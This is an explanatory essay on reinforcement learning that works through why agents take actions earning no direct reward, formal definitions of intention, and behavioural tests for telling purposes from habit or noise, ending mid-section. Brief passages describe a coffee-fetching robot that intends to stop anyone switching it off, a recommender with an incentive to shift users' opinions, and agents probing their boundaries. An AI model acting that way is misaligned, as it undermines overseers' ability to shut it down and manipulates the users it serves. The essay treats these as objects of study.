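# Why an agent takes actions that earn no direct reward, and how to trace the reason

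## Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play chess, Go and StarCraft, and AI companies now use it to train language models.

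Agents trained this way often take actions that bring no direct reward, such as picking up a key, driving back to a charging station, knocking a rival out of a game or looking for a password. An observer can nearly always suggest a reason, for example that the key opens a door to something that does bring reward. It is harder to establish that the agent picks up the key for that reason, because the action could also be a habit, noise or an accidental association. The first step in finding out is to define precisely what an action that earns no direct reward can be worth.

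### States, actions and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, sets out the usual formalism. At each time step, the agent observes the state *s* of its environment and chooses an action *a*. The environment then produces a reward *r*, which is always a single number, and a new state *s′*. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. The formalism assumes that the present state contains everything in the past that affects the future. This is rarely true of what a real agent can see, but the assumption keeps the mathematics manageable.

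Designers are supposed to reward only the outcome they ultimately want. In chess, the natural scheme gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including the capture of a queen. Sutton and Barto warn that an agent rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. So in a well-designed chess task, almost every move earns no reward, and the agent still has to tell good moves from bad ones.

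What the agent has to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead, and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). We can also treat 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so 0.99 suits an interaction expected to last about a hundred steps. When γ = 0, only the current step's reward counts.

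### Value and advantage

The value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state *s*. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. The difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action, which measures how much better it is to take *a* now than to follow the policy. One can also compare two particular actions by subtracting one Q value from the other, as long as one names the alternative.

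The return from now is the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step, and this ties the values of successive states together. The relation is the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward for the step itself, and E[V(s′)] is the value of the next state, averaged over the states that might follow. V(s) is in turn the average of Q(s,a) over the actions that the policy might choose. (For the best possible policy it is the maximum.)

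Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three cells where the only reward is 1, for reaching the exit at the bottom. With γ = 0.9, stepping towards the exit is worth 1 from the nearest cell, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the far one. The steps from the middle and far cells earn no immediate reward, so with γ = 0 their value would be 0.

### Actions that earn nothing

An action is reward-neutral if it brings no reward on its own step, so that R(s,a) = 0. Whether an action qualifies depends on the reward scheme and the state. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Each of Crafter's 22 achievements gives a reward of 1, but only the first time, and each change in health adds or subtracts 0.1. Collecting the first piece of stone therefore earns a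 reward, while collecting the next is reward-neutral, although the agent may need it for a pickaxe. A reward-neutral action still takes up a step that the agent could have used to earn a reward.

For a reward-neutral action the first term of the Bellman equation drops out:

Q(s,a) = γ E[V(s′)]

An action that earns no direct reward gets all its value from the states it leads to. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty cans around an office. The robot earns a reward of +1 for each can. If its battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue it, and the reward is −3. Driving back to recharge earns a reward of 0 and always takes the robot from low charge to high charge, so the value of recharging is exactly γ times the value of being highly charged.

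High charge is valuable because it lets the robot keep searching for cans and helps it avoid the −3 reward. V(high) combines both benefits, so it is impossible to tell from V(high) alone how much each contributes.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call this problem value ambiguity and illustrate it with a small example. An agent moves to an upper or a lower branch and gets no reward for the move. It then makes a second choice, which gives a reward of either 2 or 1, and each branch has one option that gives 2. Without discounting, both first moves have a Q value of 2, so someone who sees only that value cannot tell which of the two futures the agent expects. The example depends on a tie, and the paper's formal result covers only tasks with more than one optimal policy. The problem seems broader, though, because a Q value is an expected sum of rewards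 over all possible futures, and different combinations of futures can produce the same sum even when there is no tie.

A correct Q value measures how much an action that earns no direct reward is worth, but it doesn't show which later effect makes the action valuable. An explanation of the action has to identify that effect.

### How training passes value backwards

An agent has to estimate V or Q from experience. Temporal-difference learning, a common method, updates the estimate for a state after every step, moving it slightly towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the corridor, the cell beside the exit gains value first, then the middle cell, then the far one. Over many episodes, a step that never earned a direct reward gets a high estimate because reward usually came later.

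What the estimate does to behaviour depends on the algorithm. In Q-learning the agent estimates Q and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the highest estimate. Actor–critic methods divide the work between an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value. (The two can be separate networks or parts of one.) In the simplest version, training computes an estimate of the advantage after each step,

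r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and makes the action more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a reward-neutral action *r* is zero. The only thing that can then reinforce the action at that step is the critic's own estimate, which has to rise by enough to outweigh the discount.

After training, the actor can run without the critic. The critic may be why an action became common, but the finished policy need not contain any estimate of value. In Q-learning, value estimates determine behavior more directly, because the agent chooses actions by comparing its Q estimates.

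### What counts as reward for a language model

The same terms fit a language model, though imperfectly. Murphy treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. In the standard set-up, the reward is zero for every token except the last, when a grader scores the whole response. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, or a second model that has learned from human raters which of two answers people prefer. Some developers also score partial work, using process reward models, but these are typically harder to learn.

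If the reward comes only at the end, every token but the last is reward-neutral, so the term is nearly useless for describing single tokens. For an agent that works with tools, a larger unit makes more sense, such as one command or one message.

Strictly speaking, reward is a signal used in training to change the model's weights. When researchers test a finished model, its weights don't change, and the researchers get a task score that the model may never see. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use "grader" broadly, to include both a reward model in training and an evaluation grader at test. Because a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward internally, as they also point out, a high score is no evidence that the model was thinking about the score.

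For a language-model agent under test, a reward-neutral action is a step that does not itself add to the task score. Suppose the task is to file a report and the score depends only on whether the report arrives. Searching the disk for somebody's login is then reward-neutral, even if the login turns out to be useful. How training rewarded similar searches is a separate question, and people outside the company that trained the model often won't know the answer.

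### Two gatherers and a beam

When several agents learn in the same environment, which is called a Markov game, the next state and each agent's reward can depend on what all of them do. Murphy explains that the environment's behaviour, from any one agent's perspective, depends partly on the other agents' policies, which change as those agents learn. A value estimate that was accurate may therefore become wrong when a rival's policy changes.

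Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a game of this type, called Gathering, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. A player receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed for a fixed number of frames. Neither player receives any reward for the removal. The agents learn independently, and each treats the other as part of the environment.

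The arithmetic is easier in a simplified version of Gathering. Two agents share a patch of apples. While both are present, each collects an average of 0.5 apples per step, and an agent alone collects 1. Firing takes one step, in which the shooter collects nothing. A single shot removes the rival for the next N steps, after which the two agents share the patch again. The discount factor is 0.99, as in the original.

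Let N be 25. We need to compare the two choices only over the first 26 steps, because after that their futures are identical and cancel out.

Fire: 0 + γ + γ² + … + γ²⁵ ≈ 22.0

Gather: 0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ²⁵) ≈ 11.5

Firing's advantage over gathering is about 10.5 discounted apples. The shooter gives up half an apple on the step it spends firing, then gains half an apple on each step the rival is absent. For an absence of any N steps and a discount factor γ, the advantage is therefore ½(S − 1), where S = γ + γ² + … + γᴺ.

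| Case | Fire | Gather | Advantage of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival gone for 25 steps | 22.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Rival gone for 1 step | 0.99 | 0.995 | about 0 |
| Rival gone for 25 steps, apples so plentiful that each agent always gets 1 a step | 22.0 | 23.0 | −1 |

In all three cases the beam earns no reward and the rival disappears. When apples are plentiful, the rival's absence gains the shooter nothing, so firing leaves it one apple worse off. The discount factor γ also matters. If N is 25 but γ is 0, firing loses half an apple, and at γ = 0.5 the two choices are worth almost exactly the same.

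Sharing forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, and so is gathering now and sharing ever after. Firing with N = 25 is worth 60.5, which is 0.99 times the value of the state just after the shot (61.1), as the Bellman equation requires. Standing still for one step is also reward-neutral, and its action value is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. All of that value comes from later apples that standing still did nothing to produce. A large Q value on a reward-neutral action is therefore weak evidence that the action achieves anything. The advantage is a better guide, and for standing still it is −0.5 relative to gathering.

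The example leaves out two things that the real game has. One is that the shooter can fire again when the rival comes back. If it did so every time, its return would be about 95.7. Gathering for one step and firing on the next would be worth about 95.2, so the advantage of firing at once would shrink from 10.5 to about 0.5, even though the rival's absence brings in as many apples as before. Advantage depends on what the agent would do afterwards, so a small advantage does not show that the action's effect is unimportant.

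The example also leaves out the rival's ability to fire. If the rival could fire, removing it would give the shooter 25 steps of safety as well as extra apples. The value of firing would then come from both, and an observer with only the Q value could not tell how much came from each.

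## What it means to act for the sake of a later effect

An action value adds up the reward from everything that follows an action, so it doesn't show which effect the agent acted for. One way to test whether the agent acted for a particular effect is to suppose that the effect was going to happen anyway, and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned this test into a definition of intention, in the sense of the purpose with which an agent acts, such as opening a window to cool the room. The definition requires a model of what causes what and a measure of how good the results are for the agent, but it doesn't require awareness or deliberation.

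### A definition in three steps

As a first approximation, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Take Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. If the insurer was going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends the payment. If the car was going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire for the money, so the loss of the car is a side effect. (Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects. Ward and colleagues leave it out.)

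The same test applies to a robot surgeon whose patient will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. If the robot operates and the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death, even though the operation caused it, because guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding it more attractive. If the patient survives, the robot intended the survival, because it would have had no reason to operate if the patient would have survived anyway.

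An agent can intend the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off too early. If one of these things was going to happen without the robot's help, the robot could skip that step and still deliver the coffee. So it intends all three, including staying on, although its only goal is to deliver the coffee.

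The first approximation fails when an agent has several reasons for an action, as *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) showed. In its example, Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, so he plants a bomb at the table where they are going to have lunch. If either was going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so by the first approximation he would intend neither death. The second step therefore considers sets of outcomes. An agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a set that, guaranteed as a whole, makes the other action just as good, and no smaller set within it would do so. The last condition excludes side effects. Without it, one could add Alice's car to Bob's insurance payment and call both intended.

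The third step restricts the claim to particular circumstances, which Ward and colleagues call settings. For example, a spy sends false signals to steer enemy submarines into minefields. The spy intends the submarines to go east only in settings where the mines are in the east. If a signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield on its own, the spy wanted that result but did not intentionally cause it. The set of settings must also be as small as possible.

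### The inequality

The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, which consists of a diagram and equations. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (what the agent is trying to maximise) and everything else that varies. Arrows show which variables depend on which, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe. Each variable except the decision has an equation that determines its value from the variables pointing to it and a random input. A setting is one complete draw of these random inputs, so a policy and a setting together determine every value in the model. The framework allows only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so it covers multi-step reinforcement learning tasks.

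Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π′ an alternative from some reference set. Let Y be a set of variables and W the settings in which they are held fixed. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of Y in the settings W if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U | do(Y = Y_π in W)]

and no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality. The left side is the total utility the agent expects from what it actually does. On the right the agent follows the alternative, but in the settings W an outside hand, written "do", gives the variables in Y the values they would have had under π. Everything else on the right, including any cost of acting, follows from the alternative.

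The model here is the agent's own picture of the world. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's picture the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend the death he caused. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model. An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome that it believes will be the same whatever it does.

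### The beam, the flash and the apples

In the two-gatherer example, firing is worth 22.0 discounted apples over the 26 steps that matter, and gathering is worth 11.5. Guaranteeing different outcomes while the agent gathers gives these values:

| Guaranteed outcome | Gathering is then worth | Firing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.0 |
| The beam's flash | 11.5 | 22.0 |
| The rival's removal for 25 steps | 22.5 | 22.0 |
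| A whole apple on each of the next 25 steps | 22.5 | 22.0 |

If the removal is guaranteed, gathering beats firing by half an apple, which is what the agent would otherwise give up to shoot. So the agent intends the removal, and it also intends the extra apples, which are the purpose of the removal. Guaranteeing the flash leaves gathering at 11.5 apples, and the flash adds nothing to what the removal achieves alone, so the flash is a side effect.

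If the rival can fire back, and 25 steps of safety are worth another 3 apples, firing is worth 25.0. Gathering is worth 22.5 if only the extra apples are guaranteed and 14.5 if only the safety is. With both guaranteed, it is worth 25.5, which is more than firing. The shooter therefore intends the apples and the safety jointly, like Louis with his two victims. The definition identifies both effects as reasons, which the Q value could not do, but it doesn't measure how much each one matters.

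When apples are plentiful and nothing is guaranteed, gathering is worth 23.0 and firing 22.0. The smallest set of guarantees that makes gathering at least as good as firing is therefore empty, so by the definition the shooter intends nothing by firing. An agent that fires anyway either is wrong about the apple supply or fires because of something outside the model, such as habit.

The choice of variables also affects whether the shooter counts as intending the rival to go hungry. If the model has a variable for the apples that the rival takes from the patch, that variable lies between the removal and the shooter's extra apples, and the shooter intends it to be zero. If the model has only the rival's score, which affects nothing else, the low score is a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in a version of the trolley problem in which a man's body stops a runaway trolley.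 Someone who diverts the trolley towards him intends to hit him but not to kill him, as long as the model has separate variables for the hit and the death. If one variable covers both, the person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is relative to a model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

### What a causal diagram can rule out

Part of this analysis needs no numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision, through the outcome, to the utility. The path from firing through the removal to the apples meets this condition. The flash has no arrow leading on to reward, so the diagram alone rules it out. (If the rival learned to run from the flash, there would be such an arrow, and the flash could become a means.)

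A suitable path in a diagram shows only that the agent could intend the outcome. Under some set of equations for that diagram the agent does intend it, but the actual equations may be different. When apples are plentiful, for example, one can still draw the arrow from the rival's presence to the shooter's apples, even though the rival's presence has no effect on them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) had already reached this conclusion about instrumental goals in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, finding that a diagram can rule out such a goal but never confirm one.

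The path criterion comes from an earlier concept, the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) defined in *Agent Incentives*. Such an incentive exists on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a decision d for which

E_π*[U | do(X = X_d)] ≠ E_π*[U]

Here X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had decided d, while everything else follows the optimal policy. The expression isolates the part of a decision's effect on utility that runs through X, which statisticians call a natural indirect effect. In the two-gatherer example, the optimal choice is to fire. If the agent fires but the rival stays, as it would have done had the agent gathered, the shooter gets 11.0 apples instead of 22.0. Firing therefore gains 11.0 apples by removing the rival. Subtracting the half apple lost by firing gives the advantage of 10.5.

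Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so the system has an incentive to control opinions. If designers instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward, and the system loses that incentive.

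The two concepts have the same path criterion, but an instrumental control incentive is a property of a task and its optimal policies, while an intention is a property of the policy a particular agent follows. Because the incentive is defined by "≠", it also includes harmful effects. If the beam burns an apple that the shooter would have eaten, the shooter would be better off had the apple survived, so there is an incentive on that variable. But guaranteeing that the apple burns would not make gathering more attractive, so the shooter does not intend to burn it.

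### The rival definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner supplied many of the concepts that Ward and colleagues use, including the minimal set and the reference set, but they define the intended outcome differently. They first ask which variables the agent intends to affect. The intended value of each variable is then the possible value that gives the agent the highest expected utility. Ward and colleagues object that this value may be one the agent cannot influence. They imagine a video recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest utility. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user has fallen asleep, and not when its recommendations cause the user to watch. The criticism seems right, since an account of why an agent acts should not pick out something the action could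 not change.

Both definitions have two difficulties. The first is that what an agent counts as intending depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. In an example of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both the wage and the good impression if the alternative is not working, but only the impression if the alternative is another job at the same wage. The choice between alternatives doesn't change the verdict in the two-gatherer example, where the shooter intends the removal whether the alternative is gathering or standing still.

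The other difficulty is that the minimality condition can exclude a real end. A student studies to get good grades, which also lead to a job, and either would be reason enough to study. Guaranteeing the grades also brings the job, so the grades alone form a minimal set and the job is excluded, even though the student wants it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the example by adding a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. Ward and colleagues keep the same minimality condition, so their definition needs a similar repair.

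### Inferring intention from behaviour

Nobody can read a trained network's beliefs and utilities off a diagram, so Ward and colleagues give a second, behavioural definition. It models the real environment and uses no utility function. Instead, it uses a complete record of which policy the agent would adopt under every possible change to the environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it would change its policy once that outcome was guaranteed. As in the first definition, the sets of outcomes and settings must be minimal.

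The two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility after every intervention. The agent must also choose its policy over the alternative only when it is strictly better.

The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing the outcomes π would have produced anyway leaves the value of π unchanged. If an optimal agent switches to π′ with those outcomes guaranteed, then π′ must be at least as good as π, which is the inequality in the first definition. Conversely, if the inequality is strict, an optimal agent has to switch, and if the two sides are equal, the second assumption makes it switch.

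Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course for a coin placed in front of it, so by the definition it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible. The experiment also only approximates the definition, because putting a coin within reach doesn't quite guarantee that the agent gets it.

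Ward and colleagues then edited prompts to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When a user asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, the model said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that the model intended its first answer to get the user medical attention. In another test, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple". When they added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", the model steered the conversation towards monkeys first.

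The test gives an odd result in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. Perhaps, like Louis with the pedestrian, the model did not recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or perhaps it recognised them all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. The aspirin result has the same weakness, since the words "an ambulance is already on the way" may prompt a different kind of first-aid advice.

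Later work gives reason to take this seriously. In a small pilot, *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded prompts for language-model agents without changing their meaning. One model went from probing its boundaries in around three turns per run to almost none, although each model's broad type of outcome stayed the same. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a stronger intervention, in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence that asserted its second choice was correct but did not guarantee any outcome. The model switched in every case where it had put less than 70% on its original move, and in 62.5% of cases where it had put at least 95% on it.

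A changed answer is therefore weak evidence unless the experimenter predicted the change. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers fix in advance how the action should change when a decisive fact changes, hide that prediction from the model, and require the action to stay the same under irrelevant cues. The ambulance prompt would need added paraphrases and equally dramatic sentences that don't bring help any closer.

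### When agents are not optimal

An unchanged answer can also mislead. When the rival's removal is guaranteed, gathering earns only half an apple more than firing, out of 22.5, or about 2%. An agent that fires for the sake of the removal but falls a few per cent short of optimal could easily keep firing. For a language-model agent, running one more command often doesn't reduce the reward, so once the command's effect is guaranteed, running it and skipping it are equally good. Whether the agent drops the command then depends on the theorem's second assumption, which there is little reason to expect a real model to satisfy.

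Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is close enough to robust optimality for the theorem to hold approximately, but they prove only the exact version. They also cite *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which shows that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. This result supports inferring beliefs from behaviour, but the paper's theorems cover only tasks such as classification, in which the decision does not affect utility through the environment. They therefore exclude decisions such as firing a beam to remove a rival.

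Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) closed part of this gap in *General agents contain world models*. They consider agents that fully observe their environment and can pursue many different goals, including goals with several steps. Anyone who knows how such an agent acts for each goal can work out the environment's transition probabilities, with an error that shrinks as the agent handles longer sequences of sub-goals. If the agent handles sequences of up to 51 sub-goals with a success rate at least 90% of the best possible, the error for a transition probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.11. Nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate goals. The theorem doesn't cover a gatherer trained on a single reward, so it doesn't establish that the gatherer has a model of what its beam does.

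The behavioural test misses an intention when the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did, because guaranteeing something already certain changes nothing. Suppose that, unknown to the shooter, a third agent will remove the rival at the same moment anyway. The shooter believes its shot removes the rival, so it intends the removal, but the test doesn't detect this. Experimenters can avoid the problem by testing in environments where the outcome depends on the action, provided they know which environments those are.

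### Selected for an effect, or computing it

Suppose experimenters make the rival vanish on the next step whether or not the shooter fires, and give the shooter no sign of the change. If the trained network is frozen, it will keep firing, whatever its reasons. If they retrain it under the new arrangement, it should learn to gather instead. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls the change without retraining a post-policy intervention and the change with retraining a pre-policy intervention. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat does not adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement. Similarly, the paper counts the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

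"The agent values the action for its effects" can mean that training selected the action because of its effects, so that training with different effects would have produced different behaviour. It can also mean that the trained network now computes those effects, or a proxy for them, and chooses its actions based on the result.

Training can select an action because of its later effect even if the agent doesn't use that effect to choose the action. The standard CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, so training selected running to the right because that led to the coin. But when the coin was moved, the trained network ignored it. The banana test suggests the reverse, that a model can choose an action for its later effect even if training never rewarded that action. Training presumably never rewarded GPT-4 for getting people to mention monkeys, so the model had to infer from the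 prompt that "monkey" would lead to "banana".

Retraining can also distinguish means from ends, at least at the level of the training process. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse on ice that chooses between left and right, slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and finds cheese on the right with probability 0.9. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped the wrong way, it would learn to choose the other side. If its position no longer affected its chance of cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so position matters to the mouse only as a means. To test the gatherers the same way, one would make apples plentiful and retrain the agents both with a beam that removes others and with one that doesn't. If they fire equally often in both cases, the removal had value only through the apples.

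Ashton and Franklin (2025) reach a similar position in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. A model-free agent, which learns by trial and error without a model of its environment, cannot predict what its action will do. They conclude that such an agent may count as acting intentionally only when considered together with its training environment. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to an algorithm's design, judging intent by whether an outcome is the reason for the architecture. These are reasonable uses of the word "intent", but neither supports a claim about what a network computes when it acts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming for describing models in terms of beliefs and goals that the findings often don't justify. It is easy to make that mistake by treating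 intent in either of these senses as a fact about the network's computation.

Evidence for the second meaning has to come from the trained network itself, and even a correct response to a visible change may not be enough. If a warning light came on before the rival left in some training episodes, the network could have learned to gather whenever the light came on, without computing anything about the rival. A better test would use a new kind of warning that the network can interpret but that never appeared in training. With a language model, an experimenter can write such a warning in a sentence. Finding out why training favoured the action is harder, because it requires the training data or the means to retrain the model, and outsiders usually have neither.

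## Other explanations of a rewardless action, and tests that separate them

A gatherer may fire its beam to get more apples once its rival is gone. But several other mechanisms would produce the same shots, and some don't depend on any later effect of firing. The possible mechanisms would lead to different behavior when the beam stops working, when the rival's absence no longer brings extra apples, or when the rival leaves anyway.

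### Six rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the agent took the action at random. Reinforcement learning agents usually take some random actions during training to discover what works, and language models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw. A gatherer with eight available actions that acts at random 5% of the time will fire its beam by chance on about 0.6% of its steps, regardless of what the beam does. So a claim that an action has a purpose needs a baseline, such as how often a random agent takes the same action.

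Training can also reinforce an action that merely preceded a reward. Some algorithms make every action in an episode more likely if the total reward was high, including actions that contributed nothing. Over many varied episodes these effects tend to cancel out, because a useless action comes before poor results as often as before good ones. They may persist if training is short, or if the useless action nearly always accompanies a useful one. A gatherer that fired while walking up to apples might keep doing so because the apples reinforced the whole sequence.

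An agent may also take a rewardless action out of habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) uses psychology's standard distinction between goal-directed actions, which an agent chooses for the outcome it expects, and habitual actions, which a cue triggers whatever the outcome is now worth. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes an artificial agent that forms habits. It has two networks with the same inputs. Training penalises the first for complexity and the second for departing from the first's choices. The agent learned to walk to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one goal more often than the other. The first network learned to ignore the cue, and when the researchers disabled the second, the agent always went to the more frequent goal.

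An agent can also come to seek a means for its own sake. For example, it may want the rival gone even when there are more apples than it can collect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but left them caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

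A language model may act on associations from other training data in a task where they don't apply. For example, its training text includes many examples of keys opening doors and weapons getting rid of enemies.

Finally, the action may earn a reward that the observer doesn't know about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. An observer who thought only finishing earned reward might look for a later benefit of the circling, but hitting the targets earned reward directly.

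### What the rivals predict

The immediate effect of firing is to remove the rival, and the payoff is extra apples. An experimenter can interfere with either. The table gives the predictions for an agent that notices the change and loses something when it wastes a shot. The experimenter runs the first three tests after training has finished and trains the agent further in the last one.

| Why the agent fires | Beam no longer removes the rival | Absence brings no extra apples | Rival leaves anyway | More training where absence brings no extra apples |
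|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the apples | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Noise | Same low rate | Same low rate | Same low rate | Same low rate |
| Misplaced credit | Continues | Continues | Continues | Fades |
| Habit | Continues | Continues | Continues | Fades |
| Removal has become an end | Stops | Continues | Stops | Fades |
| Association from other data | Continues | Continues | Continues | Fades |
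| Hidden bonus for each shot | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

An agent that wants the removal for itself has a distinctive pattern: it responds to changes in the removal but not to changes in what the removal brings. A hidden bonus shows up under further training, because the bonus keeps reinforcing the shots. (If the bonus were for the rival's absence and not for the shot, the first three tests would make it look as if removal had become an end.)

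Misplaced credit, habit and association look the same in all four columns, so they need other tests. Misplaced credit should fade with more training, even in the original game, while a habit should, if anything, get stronger with repetition. An association from other data should depend on names and appearances, so if a language model plays the game, the experimenter can test for one by calling the beam a "lamp" and describing its effects exactly as before.

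### Devaluation and degradation

Psychologists developed two of these tests for animals, one of which is called outcome devaluation. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by following it with an injection that made the rat ill. When they returned the lever, it delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about pressing. Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Since both groups had been ill, the difference had to come from what the rats knew about the lever. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing even after the food they had earned was made repellent, which is the classic evidence for habit.

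Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before but breaks its connection with the lever. The experimenter delivers extra food when the animal has not pressed, until pressing makes no difference to the chance of getting food. The usual measure of the connection is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

and full degradation brings it down to zero. The test is a practical version of the guarantee in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, because the outcome now comes without the action.

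Devaluation separates two families of reinforcement learning algorithms, model-based and model-free. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model-based agent stores what each action leads to and how rewarding each state is, and uses both to work out the best action when it has to choose. If illness makes the food repellent, the agent changes one stored reward and stops pressing the lever. A model-free agent stores only an estimate of each action's value, such as Q(press). Because the illness happens away from the lever, it doesn't change that estimate, and the agent keeps pressing until enough unrewarded presses have lowered it.

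Degradation separates model-free from model-based agents less well if the agent keeps learning during the test. A model-free agent that keeps receiving free food will gradually learn that not pressing the lever is equally rewarding. It may take longer to learn this than a model-based agent, but it can do so without knowing what the lever does.

Carvalho and colleagues also describe an intermediate design, the successor representation. For each state *s*, it stores M(s,s̃), the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit each later state s̃. The value of a state is the sum of M(s,s̃) × R(s̃) over all later states. Because the rewards are stored separately, the agent can respond to a changed reward at once, so it would pass a devaluation test without simulating any consequences of its action. But it stores only the visit totals and not the individual steps, so it adapts slowly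 when an action starts leading somewhere else.

### Both tests on the gatherers

In the two-gatherer example, the rival's absence for 25 steps is worth 11.0 discounted apples, and a shot costs half an apple. If ΔP is the chance that the rival disappears when the agent fires, minus the chance that it disappears when the agent gathers, then

advantage of firing = 11.0 × ΔP − 0.5

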